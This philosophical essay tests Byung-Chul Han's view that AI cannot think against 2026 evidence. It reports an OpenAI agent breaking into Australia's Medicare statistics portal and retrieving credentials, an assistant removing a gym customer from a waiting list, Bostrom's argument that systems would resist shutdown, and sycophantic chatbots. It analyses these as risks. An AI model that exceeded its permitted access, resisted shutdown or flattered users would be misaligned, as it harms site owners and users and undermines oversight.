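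Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, no algorithm can reduce the exponent from *n* to a smaller power such as *n*<sup>0.99</sup>. The new algorithms don't come close to that, because *n* divided by the square root of its logarithm is far larger than *n*<sup>0.99</sup> when *n* is large. Complexity theorists lost a conjecture they had relied on and replaced it with a similar one. They still ask the same questions in the same terms, so this change is not what Han means by a different world.

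Some complexity theorists expect AI to stop short of bigger results. The central question of their field, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that solving it will take new techniques, and that he doesn't believe AI will find them on its own. This is close to what Han would predict, but Fortnow doesn't hold the opinion firmly. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. He admits he didn't imagine it would be finding the proofs itself in less than five years, and he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

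Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has proposed a test that would replace such guesses. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Much of what he used was already available. Special relativity was six years old, mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein had also noticed that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. Nobody yet had the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time, which explains both the falling person and Mercury's orbit.

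The test is well chosen because it asks for a new framework rather than the answer to a question someone has already made precise. Examiners can also recognize a right answer, which they couldn't do if they asked today's models for the physics of the next century. But the test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so a failure might only show that the model had too little to learn from. A single later textbook in the training data could invalidate a success. Asking for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity would also give the model the question, and choosing that question was a large part of Einstein's achievement.

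Einstein's experience also supports Han's account. He later said that the thought of a person in free fall had startled him, and he spent eight years working out what it meant. After his equations gave the right orbit for Mercury, he was beside himself with excitement for days, which matches what Han says *Geist* originally meant, being outside oneself. This second example fits Han's account less well, however, because the excitement came after the discovery and so can't have produced it.

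If a model passed the test, Han could, as with any other capability, admit that an event in his sense doesn't require a being that the world can grip. Or he could say that the model had only recovered what people already knew, since the examiners knew the theory. That second answer would be weak, because the model would not have known it. But a failure wouldn't prove Han right either, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity, and he would not want to say that none of them could think.

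### Answers that a computer can check

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe AI's weaknesses differently. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they write of a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if there is a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right. Proving a theorem in Lean is an especially clear example, because the computer either accepts the proof or rejects it. Deciding which conjecture deserves ten years of work is open-ended, and so is judging whether a new theory is illuminating or merely correct.

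An engineer can explain such a gap without mentioning mood, because reinforcement learning depends on scores. A model can make millions of attempts and learn from each if a program can score them, but it gets very little to learn from if the scores have to come from experts who take months to decide and then disagree. On this explanation, AI did so well in mathematics in 2026 because proofs are easy to check, and its success there is weak evidence of how well it would choose a research programme.

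Han would say the gap exists because nobody can decide what is worth asking unless something matters to them. If the engineer is right that the trouble is a lack of scores, the gap should narrow as developers find better ways to judge open-ended work, for example by training a model on how later mathematicians used earlier ideas. If Han is right, better scores should make the machine good at imitating past judgements of importance, but it should still fail to recognize an important question of a kind nobody has valued before. Einstein's question about the falling person was of that kind in 1907, when most physicists saw no need to replace Newton's theory of gravity.

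## AI agents that caused harm in 2026, and whether thinking matters for risk

An AI system can cause trouble without choosing its own questions. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out a task step by step using tools such as a web browser, broke into an Australian government website while looking for a statistic that someone had told it to find. If Han is right, it did this without thinking. His claim that AI cannot think therefore supports the conclusion that AI is not dangerous only if causing harm requires thinking in his sense. The claim may still sound reassuring, because people often imagine a dangerous machine as one that has become conscious and wants something.

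### The break-in at the Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, has a public website of Medicare statistics. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation of why its agent was on the site. The company was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. It gives such models research questions on many subjects, which they are meant to answer from published statistics. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

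Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent, while looking for the figure, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare portal and found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It listed the server's files, read parts of the program and its settings, and created a small test file.

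OpenAI first told Services Australia by email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys. In a later statement that Gibson quotes, it said the agent had retrieved credentials, as well as internal files and aggregate statistics. According to both accounts, the agent did not reach any patient's records. OpenAI says the agent took these actions "still with the objective of trying to find the information" it had been looking for.

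In its review, the company also found activity at three other Australian sites, including the institute the agent had tried first. At one of them, a Victorian health agency, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query the reporting system for survey statistics. OpenAI has since published other cases in which its agents took steps that nobody had authorized.

### Who knew, and what the government did

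In July, an agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because that hack led it to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. The details in the table come from Information Age, except for the public announcement, which comes from SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
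| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the flaw exists |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it |
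| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

On 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the break-in and its handling of it. Albanese later called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said that its direct implications were minor. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), his government announced on 10 November that it would set up an AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalize companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned.

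The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticizes OpenAI for reporting the break-in late and for the way it reported it. It also criticizes the government's own procedures. These work well against the malicious attacks officials had prepared for, but they did not help officials recognize this new kind of incident, in which the agent was looking up the cost of skin medicines.

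### What explains the break-in

The agent had a goal, and when one way of reaching it failed, it tried another. The server had a flaw, the agent had enough information about web servers to find it, and nothing in OpenAI's set-up stopped the agent from using it. Together these facts explain the break-in without reference to pathos, a mood or a world in Heidegger's sense. If the figure had been on the first page it opened, the agent would presumably have stopped there, and without internet access it couldn't have reached the server.

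It does mention a goal, but a program can have a goal in a sense that doesn't require wishes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to protect its queen, without believing that losing the queen would upset it. Dennett called this taking the "intentional stance". In this sense the agent wanted the figure on skin medicines, because it adapted its actions to its circumstances in ways that made finding the figure more likely.

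If an investigator learned that the agent had also felt a longing for the figure, that would be a remarkable finding, but she would recommend the same repairs. OpenAI says it has added network restrictions, more monitoring and controls that block live internet access, and these work equally well whether or not the agent longs for anything. A functional emotion like Claude's desperation might have made the agent more persistent, but that wouldn't change the repairs either.

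The agent found a way in through a reporting page. This counts against an objection that Han could make, and Dreyfus might have made, that only a being with a world can recognize such a page as a way in.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security and intelligence agency, describes a much smaller case that fits the same pattern (ASD, 2026). An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list and couldn't undo this. Her removal can be explained without saying that the assistant disliked her, since she was in the way of a booking and the assistant was able to remove her.

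Newspapers often write that such agents have "gone rogue". In Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* to the July hack, the computer scientist Albert Zomaya objects that this wrongly suggests the system has developed a mind or motive of its own. He is right, and if anything this makes the incidents more worrying. An agent can cause such break-ins during routine use just by pursuing the task it was given, so it is not enough for developers to watch for the rare event of a machine developing its own motive.

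The government's review also proposes a "failure to prevent" offence, which could cover harm that nobody intended. A company would be guilty if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Criminal courts usually ask what the accused knew or meant, a test that is hard to apply to an AI agent. Under the proposed offence, a court could reach a verdict without deciding whether the model thinks.

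### Why "cannot think" does not mean "not dangerous"

The reassuring argument has a hidden premise, the second of these:

1. No AI system thinks in Han's sense.
2. Only something that thinks in Han's sense can be dangerous.
3. Therefore no AI system is dangerous.

The second premise is false as it stands, because floods and viruses kill people. The Medicare agent is a counterexample to a narrower version, that only a thinker can be dangerous in the way a burglar is, by getting around obstacles. No incident so far refutes a still narrower version, that only a thinker could take control of a society and keep it while people resisted. But that is a claim about capability, and Han's account of mood gives no reason to believe it.

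In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book that helped make AI risk a public issue, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Heidegger would call all of that calculation, so Bostrom's argument is about the ability that Han says machines have.

Bostrom's argument has two main parts. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A system could be far better at planning than any human and use this skill only to count the grains of sand on a beach. It wouldn't have to notice that counting sand is a waste of time, because being good at planning doesn't require noticing this.

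The second part is instrumental convergence, the claim that some intermediate aims are useful for very many final goals. A system that counts sand can count more if it has more computers, knows more, and nobody switches it off. It would therefore have a reason to seek resources and resist being switched off, though it doesn't enjoy power or fear death. The Medicare agent is a weak example of this. Answering a question about skin medicines doesn't in itself require reading a server's source code, but access to the server was a possible way to get an answer. This one case doesn't show that more capable systems will seek power, since the agent didn't try to keep its access or gain more for later.

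There are good objections to Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, not what developers are likely to build, and a model that learns from human writing may pick up human concerns along with its skills. Bostrom also needs a reason to think machines will become capable enough to defeat people who try to stop them. Han's thesis adds nothing to these objections, because a machine that nothing could grip could still be very good at planning, and the sand-counter would be just as dangerous if Han is right.

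Han's view weakens one objection to Bostrom's case for existential risk from AI. In a 2022 article, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that this case relies on two different ideas of intelligence. A machine would need *general* intelligence to overpower humanity, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which takes goals as given. A generally intelligent system could also reflect on its goals, and might then conclude that a goal such as counting sand isn't worth anyone's life. In Han's view, a machine never steps back from the goal it has been set, however capable it becomes. If he is right, a very capable machine is more likely to keep pursuing a bad goal, and people have more reason to worry about which goals they give it.

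### Landgrebe and Smith's argument for safety

Some critics of AI do conclude that it is safe because of what machines can't do. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear* (2022, second edition 2025), Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no computer will ever equal human intelligence. They base this on mathematics rather than on mood, as Han does.

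Landgrebe and Smith's argument starts from complex systems, such as the human brain and nervous system. A thousand rolls of a die are a good guide to the next thousand because the die keeps behaving in the same way, but each remark in a conversation changes what can sensibly follow, and a speaker may at any point change the subject or make a new joke. They conclude that no set of past conversations is a representative sample of future ones, so a machine that learns from samples can't master conversation. They think writing equations for the brain won't help either, because nobody can solve or even formulate equations that predict such a system. They also deny that a machine could have a will, and therefore that it could want to take over.

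Their conclusion about safety is much better supported than the one a reader might draw from Han, because they give a reason to expect machines to be *bad* at things. But two of their steps are doubtful and resemble a mistake Dreyfus made about chess. People hold conversations without being able to predict them mathematically. A machine may likewise need only to cope with what comes up, and language models now cope with a great deal that was not in their training data.

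Landgrebe and Smith's other doubtful step is to infer "harmless" from "less intelligent than people overall". This assumes that a machine must match human intelligence in every area before it can do catastrophic damage or gain control over people, which isn't obvious. A system that is very bad at small talk might still be better than any human at finding flaws in software, and thousands of copies of it could run at once. A machine also doesn't need a will to attack something, since a task was enough for the Medicare agent.

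They could fairly answer that getting into a statistics portal is far from ruling the world. They expect machines to fail in complex situations, and a machine trying to rule anything for long would face one, because it would have to deal with people who notice what it is doing, change their behaviour and try to shut it down. Present agents do have trouble in unfamiliar situations, as the simulated greenhouses showed, so the premise may be true. But it is a forecast about performance, and each new model gives more evidence for or against it.

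### Whether a machine is more dangerous because nothing matters to it

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise about affect. They argue that if nothing matters to a machine, it will do things that any normal person would shrink from, much as a psychopath does.

This has some merit. A statistician given the agent's task might also have noticed the flaw in the server, but she would probably have left it alone because she was afraid for her job, ashamed to be caught, or felt that the files belonged to somebody else. These feelings would have restrained her before she considered any rule. The agent had no such restraint, and OpenAI had not added enough safeguards to make up for it.

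But affect makes people do harm as well as refrain from it. A husband reads his wife's messages because jealousy has gripped him, and a machine that nothing can grip has no motive for revenge. The comparison with psychopaths is also misleading. A pocket calculator is indifferent to everything and is safe, whereas a psychopath typically wants money, sex or admiration and lacks concern for the people he uses to get them.

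The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a more exact account of the danger. When a system optimizes a goal that depends on only some of the things it can affect, he points out, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a program chooses the speed *v*, in kilometres per hour, for a 100-kilometre delivery, and its only goal is to minimize the travel time, 100/*v* hours. It will choose the highest speed the van can reach. If the program also has to count the risk of an accident as a loss of (*v*/100)<sup>2</sup> hours, it minimizes

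100/*v* + (*v*/100)<sup>2</sup>,

and the best speed is about 79 km/h. Nothing matters to the program in either case. It drives safely in the second because its goal includes the danger.

So indifference is dangerous in a capable system when the goal leaves out something important and nothing else restrains the system. Developers can't list everything important, which is Dreyfus's problem of relevance. A language model has an advantage over the delivery program because it has learned from human writing that people object to break-ins. The Medicare agent could probably have said so if asked, but it broke in anyway, much as Elliot gave sensible answers in the laboratory and acted against them outside it.

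### Proposals for machines that care

If affect makes people act on such knowledge, engineers might try to give machines some. *Preventing antisocial robots*, a 2023 paper in *Science Robotics* by Leonardo Christov-Moore, Antonio Damasio (Elliot's neurologist) and colleagues, proposes this. They think that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognize feelings and respond politely, which a skilled manipulator also does. They want a robot to be vulnerable first, with an internal condition it has to maintain, as an animal maintains its temperature and energy. It would then learn to use its own condition to model that of others, so that harm to them registered as a kind of harm to itself.

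A simulation by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, another of the co-authors, gives the idea some support. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), simple agents had to get food to keep up their own energy, and could also help a partner. They learned to help when the partner's distress worsened their own condition, but not when they could only observe how the partner was doing.

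That result fits the view that knowing about suffering isn't enough to make anyone act. But the agents were trying to keep certain numbers within a good range, and the coupling made one agent's number depend on another's. The delivery program works the same way, with the risk of an accident in place of a partner's hunger. The simulation shows that an agent helps when its goal includes its partner's condition. It doesn't show that the agent has to feel anything, or that vulnerability is the only way to give it such a goal.

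Vulnerability also brings its own risk, because a robot with a condition to protect has a reason to protect it against people, including those who want to switch it off. Bostrom's sand-counter would resist being switched off only so that it could keep counting sand, whereas this robot would be built to look after itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues rely on empathy to outweigh self-interest. In humans it often doesn't, and the psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that it also favours people who are nearby or attractive over larger numbers of strangers. Empathy probably wouldn't have prevented the Medicare break-in either, because no patient was in pain and the agent was only entering a server it had no right to enter.

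Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, suggested at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI. He doubts that people can keep control of machines much more intelligent than they are, and the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts technically.

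His comparison explains why a superior being might go on caring for an inferior one, which a list of prohibitions does not. But a mother's instincts evolved because her genes survive through her child, and nothing similar ties an AI system to its users. Mothers also constantly overrule their babies for the babies' own good, so an AI that loved people in the same way might keep them safe and decide everything for them. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton at the same conference and called instead for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

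If either proposal produced machines with real feelings, those machines could suffer, possibly in very large numbers. For this reason, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called in 2021 for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. For safety, a machine would need only the functional part of care. Developers who also tried to add the feeling would take a serious moral risk for a benefit nobody has demonstrated.

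Han would say that none of this is care, because a robot told to maintain a condition is only calculating how to reach a goal that engineers set. He may be right, but a robot that reliably calculated how not to hurt anyone would still be safe. Care in Heidegger's sense means that a person's own life is at issue for them, which is true of torturers as well as nurses, so it doesn't imply kindness. Heidegger understood being gripped better than most people, and he still joined the Nazi party in 1933. If engineers ever built a machine that could think in Han's sense, they would still have to find out what moved it and what it was likely to do as a result.

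## People who think with AI, and Han's warning that they become like it

Han writes in the AI chapter of *Undinge* that the greatest danger of machine intelligence is that human thinking will adapt to it and become mechanical. This claim about users is easier to study than most of what he says about machines, because millions of people now write, learn and work with AI.

### From *Undinge* to the Barcelona speech

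Han gave a more political version of the warning in Oviedo in October 2025, when he accepted the Princess of Asturias Award. La Nación's *Byung-Chul Han, al recibir el Premio Princesa de Asturias* (2025) quotes the speech at length. Han says that he is not against AI, which can be very useful if people use it for good and humane ends. But he sees an enormous risk that human beings will end up as slaves of their own creation, and he says that AI can serve to control and manipulate people. Just before this, he had said that he would have no objection to smartphones as tools, but that the phone now uses its owner. He wants politicians to regulate technology and not merely keep pace with it.

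In November 2026, Han received an honorary doctorate from Ramon Llull University in a Barcelona basilica. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Filozof Byung-Chul Han'a İspanya'daki Ramon Llull Üniversitesince fahri doktora verildi*, he repeated almost word for word his statement in Oviedo that technology without political control or ethics can take a monstrous form and enslave people. He also said that technology makes human souls uniform, and he proposed an "architecture of the soul" that would help people rediscover meaning and their ties to one another. The university's architecture and philosophy faculties had jointly nominated him, which may explain the metaphor.

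The speeches combine dangers that need different remedies. A law can forbid a government from using AI to manipulate voters. The danger in *Undinge* can arise without anyone doing wrong. When a student asks a chatbot what to think of a novel, neither she nor the company that runs the chatbot breaks a rule. Regulation can't make her read the novel, though it could change what the chatbot is like.

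### How a tool without resistance could change thinking

Han doesn't explain in the AI chapter how thinking would become mechanical. He comes closest in the next chapter, where he compares old and new Mickey Mouse cartoons. In the early ones, the hero constantly fights with doors, chairs and folding beds that attack him. In the recent series *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse*, when Mickey and his friends get into difficulty, they call for a gadget that looks like a round smartphone. It shows them four items, and they pick the one that solves the problem. Han concludes that even small children now learn that there is a quick solution for everything and that life consists of solving problems.

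This is thin evidence about society, since the new series is for preschool children and the old films were for cinema audiences of all ages. But it shows what Han means. Mickey chooses among options that something else has laid out, which is how Han describes AI, and he is never surprised because nothing gets in his way. Han extended the picture to adults in Oviedo, saying in the English version published by the Fundación Princesa de Asturias that everything is instantly available and that the world "resembles a gigantic warehouse where everything becomes consumable". *Artificial Intelligence and the erosion of community ties*, an article on Han and AI, uses his vocabulary to argue that digitalization promotes a "regime of positivity" that shuts out the negativity, or resistance, which makes people human.

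Suppose a man has to speak at his brother's funeral. He writes that his brother was generous, then stops because that isn't quite true. His brother gave things away and reminded people of it for years. While looking for an honest word, the man notices that he is still angry, and he writes a better speech. If he had asked a chatbot for a eulogy for a generous brother, he could have chosen among four decent drafts within a minute and might never have stopped. In Han's terms, the man started thinking because he was affected by a sentence he couldn't get right.

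This is plausible, but most of the resistance people meet has no value. Filling in a tax return, for example, doesn't help anyone discover an old anger. Han's warning holds only if AI removes more valuable resistance than it frees time for. That depends on what people use AI for and how its designers build it.

Liu and colleagues share the worry. They borrow the phrase "Loop-in-the-Human" to describe human thought coming to resemble the algorithms that people were supposed to oversee. Yet in their study of people mending clothes, one woman re-examined how the fabric felt after the chatbot offered its own guess, and found something she hadn't expected. Another participant found the chatbot useful when it was wrong, because its mistakes made them examine what they were doing. The researchers partly operated the chatbot behind the scenes, so the study doesn't show how an ordinary product would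 behave. It does suggest that software can create resistance as well as remove it.

### Essays written with ChatGPT

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known study of mental effort, an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers divided 54 people into three groups of 18. Over three sessions, one group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. In a fourth session with 18 of the participants, those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had used no tools wrote with it. The study took four months.

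The researchers used electrodes on the participants' scalps to measure how strongly electrical activity in different places was linked. These links were strongest in people who wrote unaided, weaker in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from what they had written minutes before. When they later wrote without help, the links in their brain activity were still weaker than the researchers expected.

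The study's evidence is weak, though Han's readers might take it as a picture of thinking becoming mechanical. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it would have needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The researchers also ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses of the brain data. Even if there were no real differences, about 50 of 1,000 such tests would pass the usual 5% threshold, and Stanković and colleagues could not tell how consistently the researchers had corrected for this. The study's paper also gives opposite results in two places for accurate quoting in the fourth session.

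The more interesting objections are about what the measurements mean. Weaker links between electrodes may reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than less thought. People who let ChatGPT write half an essay may feel less ownership simply because they wrote less of it. The search engine group could quote their essays as well as the group with no tools, so outside help doesn't generally make people forget what they wrote. Stanković and colleagues add that emotional involvement might even rise with ChatGPT, because writers are less frustrated. Han would say that reducing the frustration is the problem, because the man with the eulogy needed to be frustrated.

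*ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (Georgiou, 2025) reports another experiment, which randomly assigned students to write an argument with or without ChatGPT and then had them rate their own mental effort, attention and depth of processing. The ChatGPT group gave lower ratings. But a labour-saving tool should reduce effort, so the result is worrying only if the students needed the practice.

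A study of learning comes closer to showing that they did. *PAUSE* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 3.2 million exercises that students did with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. Other things also changed during those years, so AI may not explain all of the decline. The analysis is still better evidence of lasting harm than the brain recordings, because it covers real studying over a long period and the supervised tests measured what students could do alone. However, the harm it found is to knowledge and skill.

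Han's picture of Mickey choosing from a menu fits a survey of office workers better. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), frequent users of generative AI said they made less mental effort and described a shift from "doing" to "overseeing". Someone who spends the day accepting or rejecting drafts is choosing among given options, but editors and managers did that long before AI, and many of them think hard. Whether an overseer thinks in Han's sense depends on whether the drafts can still bother her enough that she throws them all out and asks a different question.

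### Doctors who had got used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyze the same video and draw a box around anything suspicious. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who are used to these boxes perform when the AI is off.

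Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 very experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, when the centres used AI only on some days, the doctors found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it (145 of 648). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and so were less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was running.

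A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often doctors found adenomas in the Polish study and polyps of at least 5 millimetres in the Norwegian one. Because these measures differ, only the changes within a row are comparable.

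| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after getting used to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first column to the last for either Norwegian group. The trial could have missed a small decline, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase. These doctors had also gained more than a year of practice by then, which may have hidden a loss.

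A bigger problem with the Polish result is that the doctors were busier in the second period. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did 1,382 colonoscopies, compared with 795 in the first period. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The doctors also found less with the AI on than they had before it arrived, which is odd because AI usually helps. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. Unless the Polish difference was due to chance, either the doctors had become less attentive with or without the AI, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the pace of work.

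Both studies might be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors kept their skill but paid less attention while they expected the AI to come back.

Some other results are also reassuring. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally, although the study compared only six doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a Japanese study, calls that study's results reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

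Finding adenomas is calculation in Heidegger's sense, because the doctor knows in advance what she is looking for. A doctor who misses more of them hasn't become like the machine, which scans continuously. Han could make a stronger argument about the doctor's attention than about her skill. If thinking is an answer, as he holds, a doctor who waits for the AI's box to appear on the screen relies on the machine to pick out what she should answer. This is a fair use of the Polish study if its result holds up, but the Norwegian doctors apparently went back to looking for themselves once the boxes were gone.

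### Whether AI makes people's ideas more alike

Han's remark in Barcelona that technology makes souls uniform has better support, at least for what people write. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which some people made up metaphors alone, some received ideas from AI, and some had their own ideas and let AI polish the wording.

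The researchers used a computer to turn each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close each list was to the average of the others. Metaphors with the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated ones score much lower. People who got their ideas from AI produced the most similar metaphors, which scored about 0.036 higher than those of people who worked alone. That difference is too small to notice in a single metaphor. But when AI only polished the wording, the metaphors stayed varied.

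This result helps Han's case more than any other in this research. If being affected matters anywhere in writing, it should matter in forming the idea, and AI reduced the variety of ideas but not of phrasing. The man with the eulogy could apparently let a chatbot correct his grammar without much risk, if he had already noticed that he was angry.

Other studies also suggest that sameness is a problem for groups more than for individuals. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people using ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike. It also reports an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each additional GPT-4 essay, even when researchers changed the instructions to get more variety. A thousand applicants could therefore each submit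 a better essay while the admissions office reads fewer ideas, and no applicant would notice the loss or have a reason to stop using AI.

AI can also make writing more alike by moving it towards a particular style. Gesnot (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought*, mentions a study in which Indian writers who accepted suggestions from a Western language model moved towards Western style and lost details specific to their culture. *PAUSE* describes another in which AI made people's email replies more polished and uniformly positive, a kind of positivity Han criticises in his books. Recipients trusted the sender less if they suspected that AI had helped.

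But sameness depends on how people arrange the work, which they can change. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) treats sameness as a question of how people and AI divide the work, and tests what happens when a person steps in at different stages of a text that AI mostly writes. The metaphor study suggests that people writing in a second language could use AI in their native one, since groups with a mix of languages produced more varied metaphors. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several specialized assistants might expose writers to more ideas than one general assistant, but also distract them more.

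Variety is also a poor measure of being affected. A program that picked words at random would produce extremely varied texts without being moved by anything. People who write condolence letters to a widow often write nearly the same letter, and most of them mean it. We would expect a loss of variety if Han were right, but we would also expect it if many people asked the same adviser, even a wise human one.

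### Chatbots that agree with their users

Han says in Oviedo that AI can be used to manipulate people. Flattery is one way to do this, and it also removes resistance. A company earns more if people return to its chatbot, and people like to hear that they are right. In "Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence", a *Science* article cited in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues report that flattering chatbots make people less willing to put things right with others and more inclined to come back to the chatbot.

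Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and describes the quarrel to a friend, who asks whether she was late again. The question is unpleasant, but it may prompt her to see the quarrel from her sister's side. A chatbot that tells her she did nothing wrong gives her no such prompt. Of everything researchers have found about people who use AI, this fits Han's account best, because another person's view disappears.

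People don't have to be forced to use such a chatbot. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* mentions an experiment in which people preferred more automated help because it was easier, although it did less for their thinking. If users choose the product that takes the least effort, a company that builds some resistance into its chatbot may lose customers to one that doesn't. The regulation Han calls for could help here. Regulators could require companies to test whether their chatbots flatter users and to publish the results, though they can't order people to be moved. Flattery also seems easier to correct than a lack of mood would be, since developers can train a model to disagree when there is good reason to.

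### Whether the warning depends on AI not thinking

The experiments on essays, colonoscopies and metaphors measured effort, skill and variety, not whether anything in the task gripped the participants. A person can work hard, detect every adenoma and write an unusual metaphor without being gripped by anything. Someone might also let AI do most of her work and be moved by a great deal in the time she saves.

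A researcher could test Han's claim more directly by following people after the task. She might ask 400 people to write about a decision they regret, half of them with a chatbot, and then ask them six months later whether they still think about the decision, whether they see it differently, and whether they have spoken to anyone involved. If the chatbot users had done these things much less often, that would support his claim in a way that no brain recording does. Han might object that a questionnaire can't capture being gripped, but he also says that thinking opens a new view of the world, and people can usually report that their view of something has changed.

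This is true whether or not AI thinks. If a friend of the student read the novel, was deeply moved and told her what to say in class, the friend would have thought, in both Han's sense and the ordinary one, but the student still wouldn't have. She would be no better off borrowing the opinion of a machine that could be moved by a novel.

Han's wording depends on the claim that AI only calculates. He warns that people will become *like* the machine, which is a warning only if the machine lacks something they have. If AI turned out to think, a person who came to resemble it would not have become mechanical. Han would then have to warn that the student might become dependent on AI. That warning is less striking, but she could check it more easily, by closing the chatbot and trying to say what she thought of the book.
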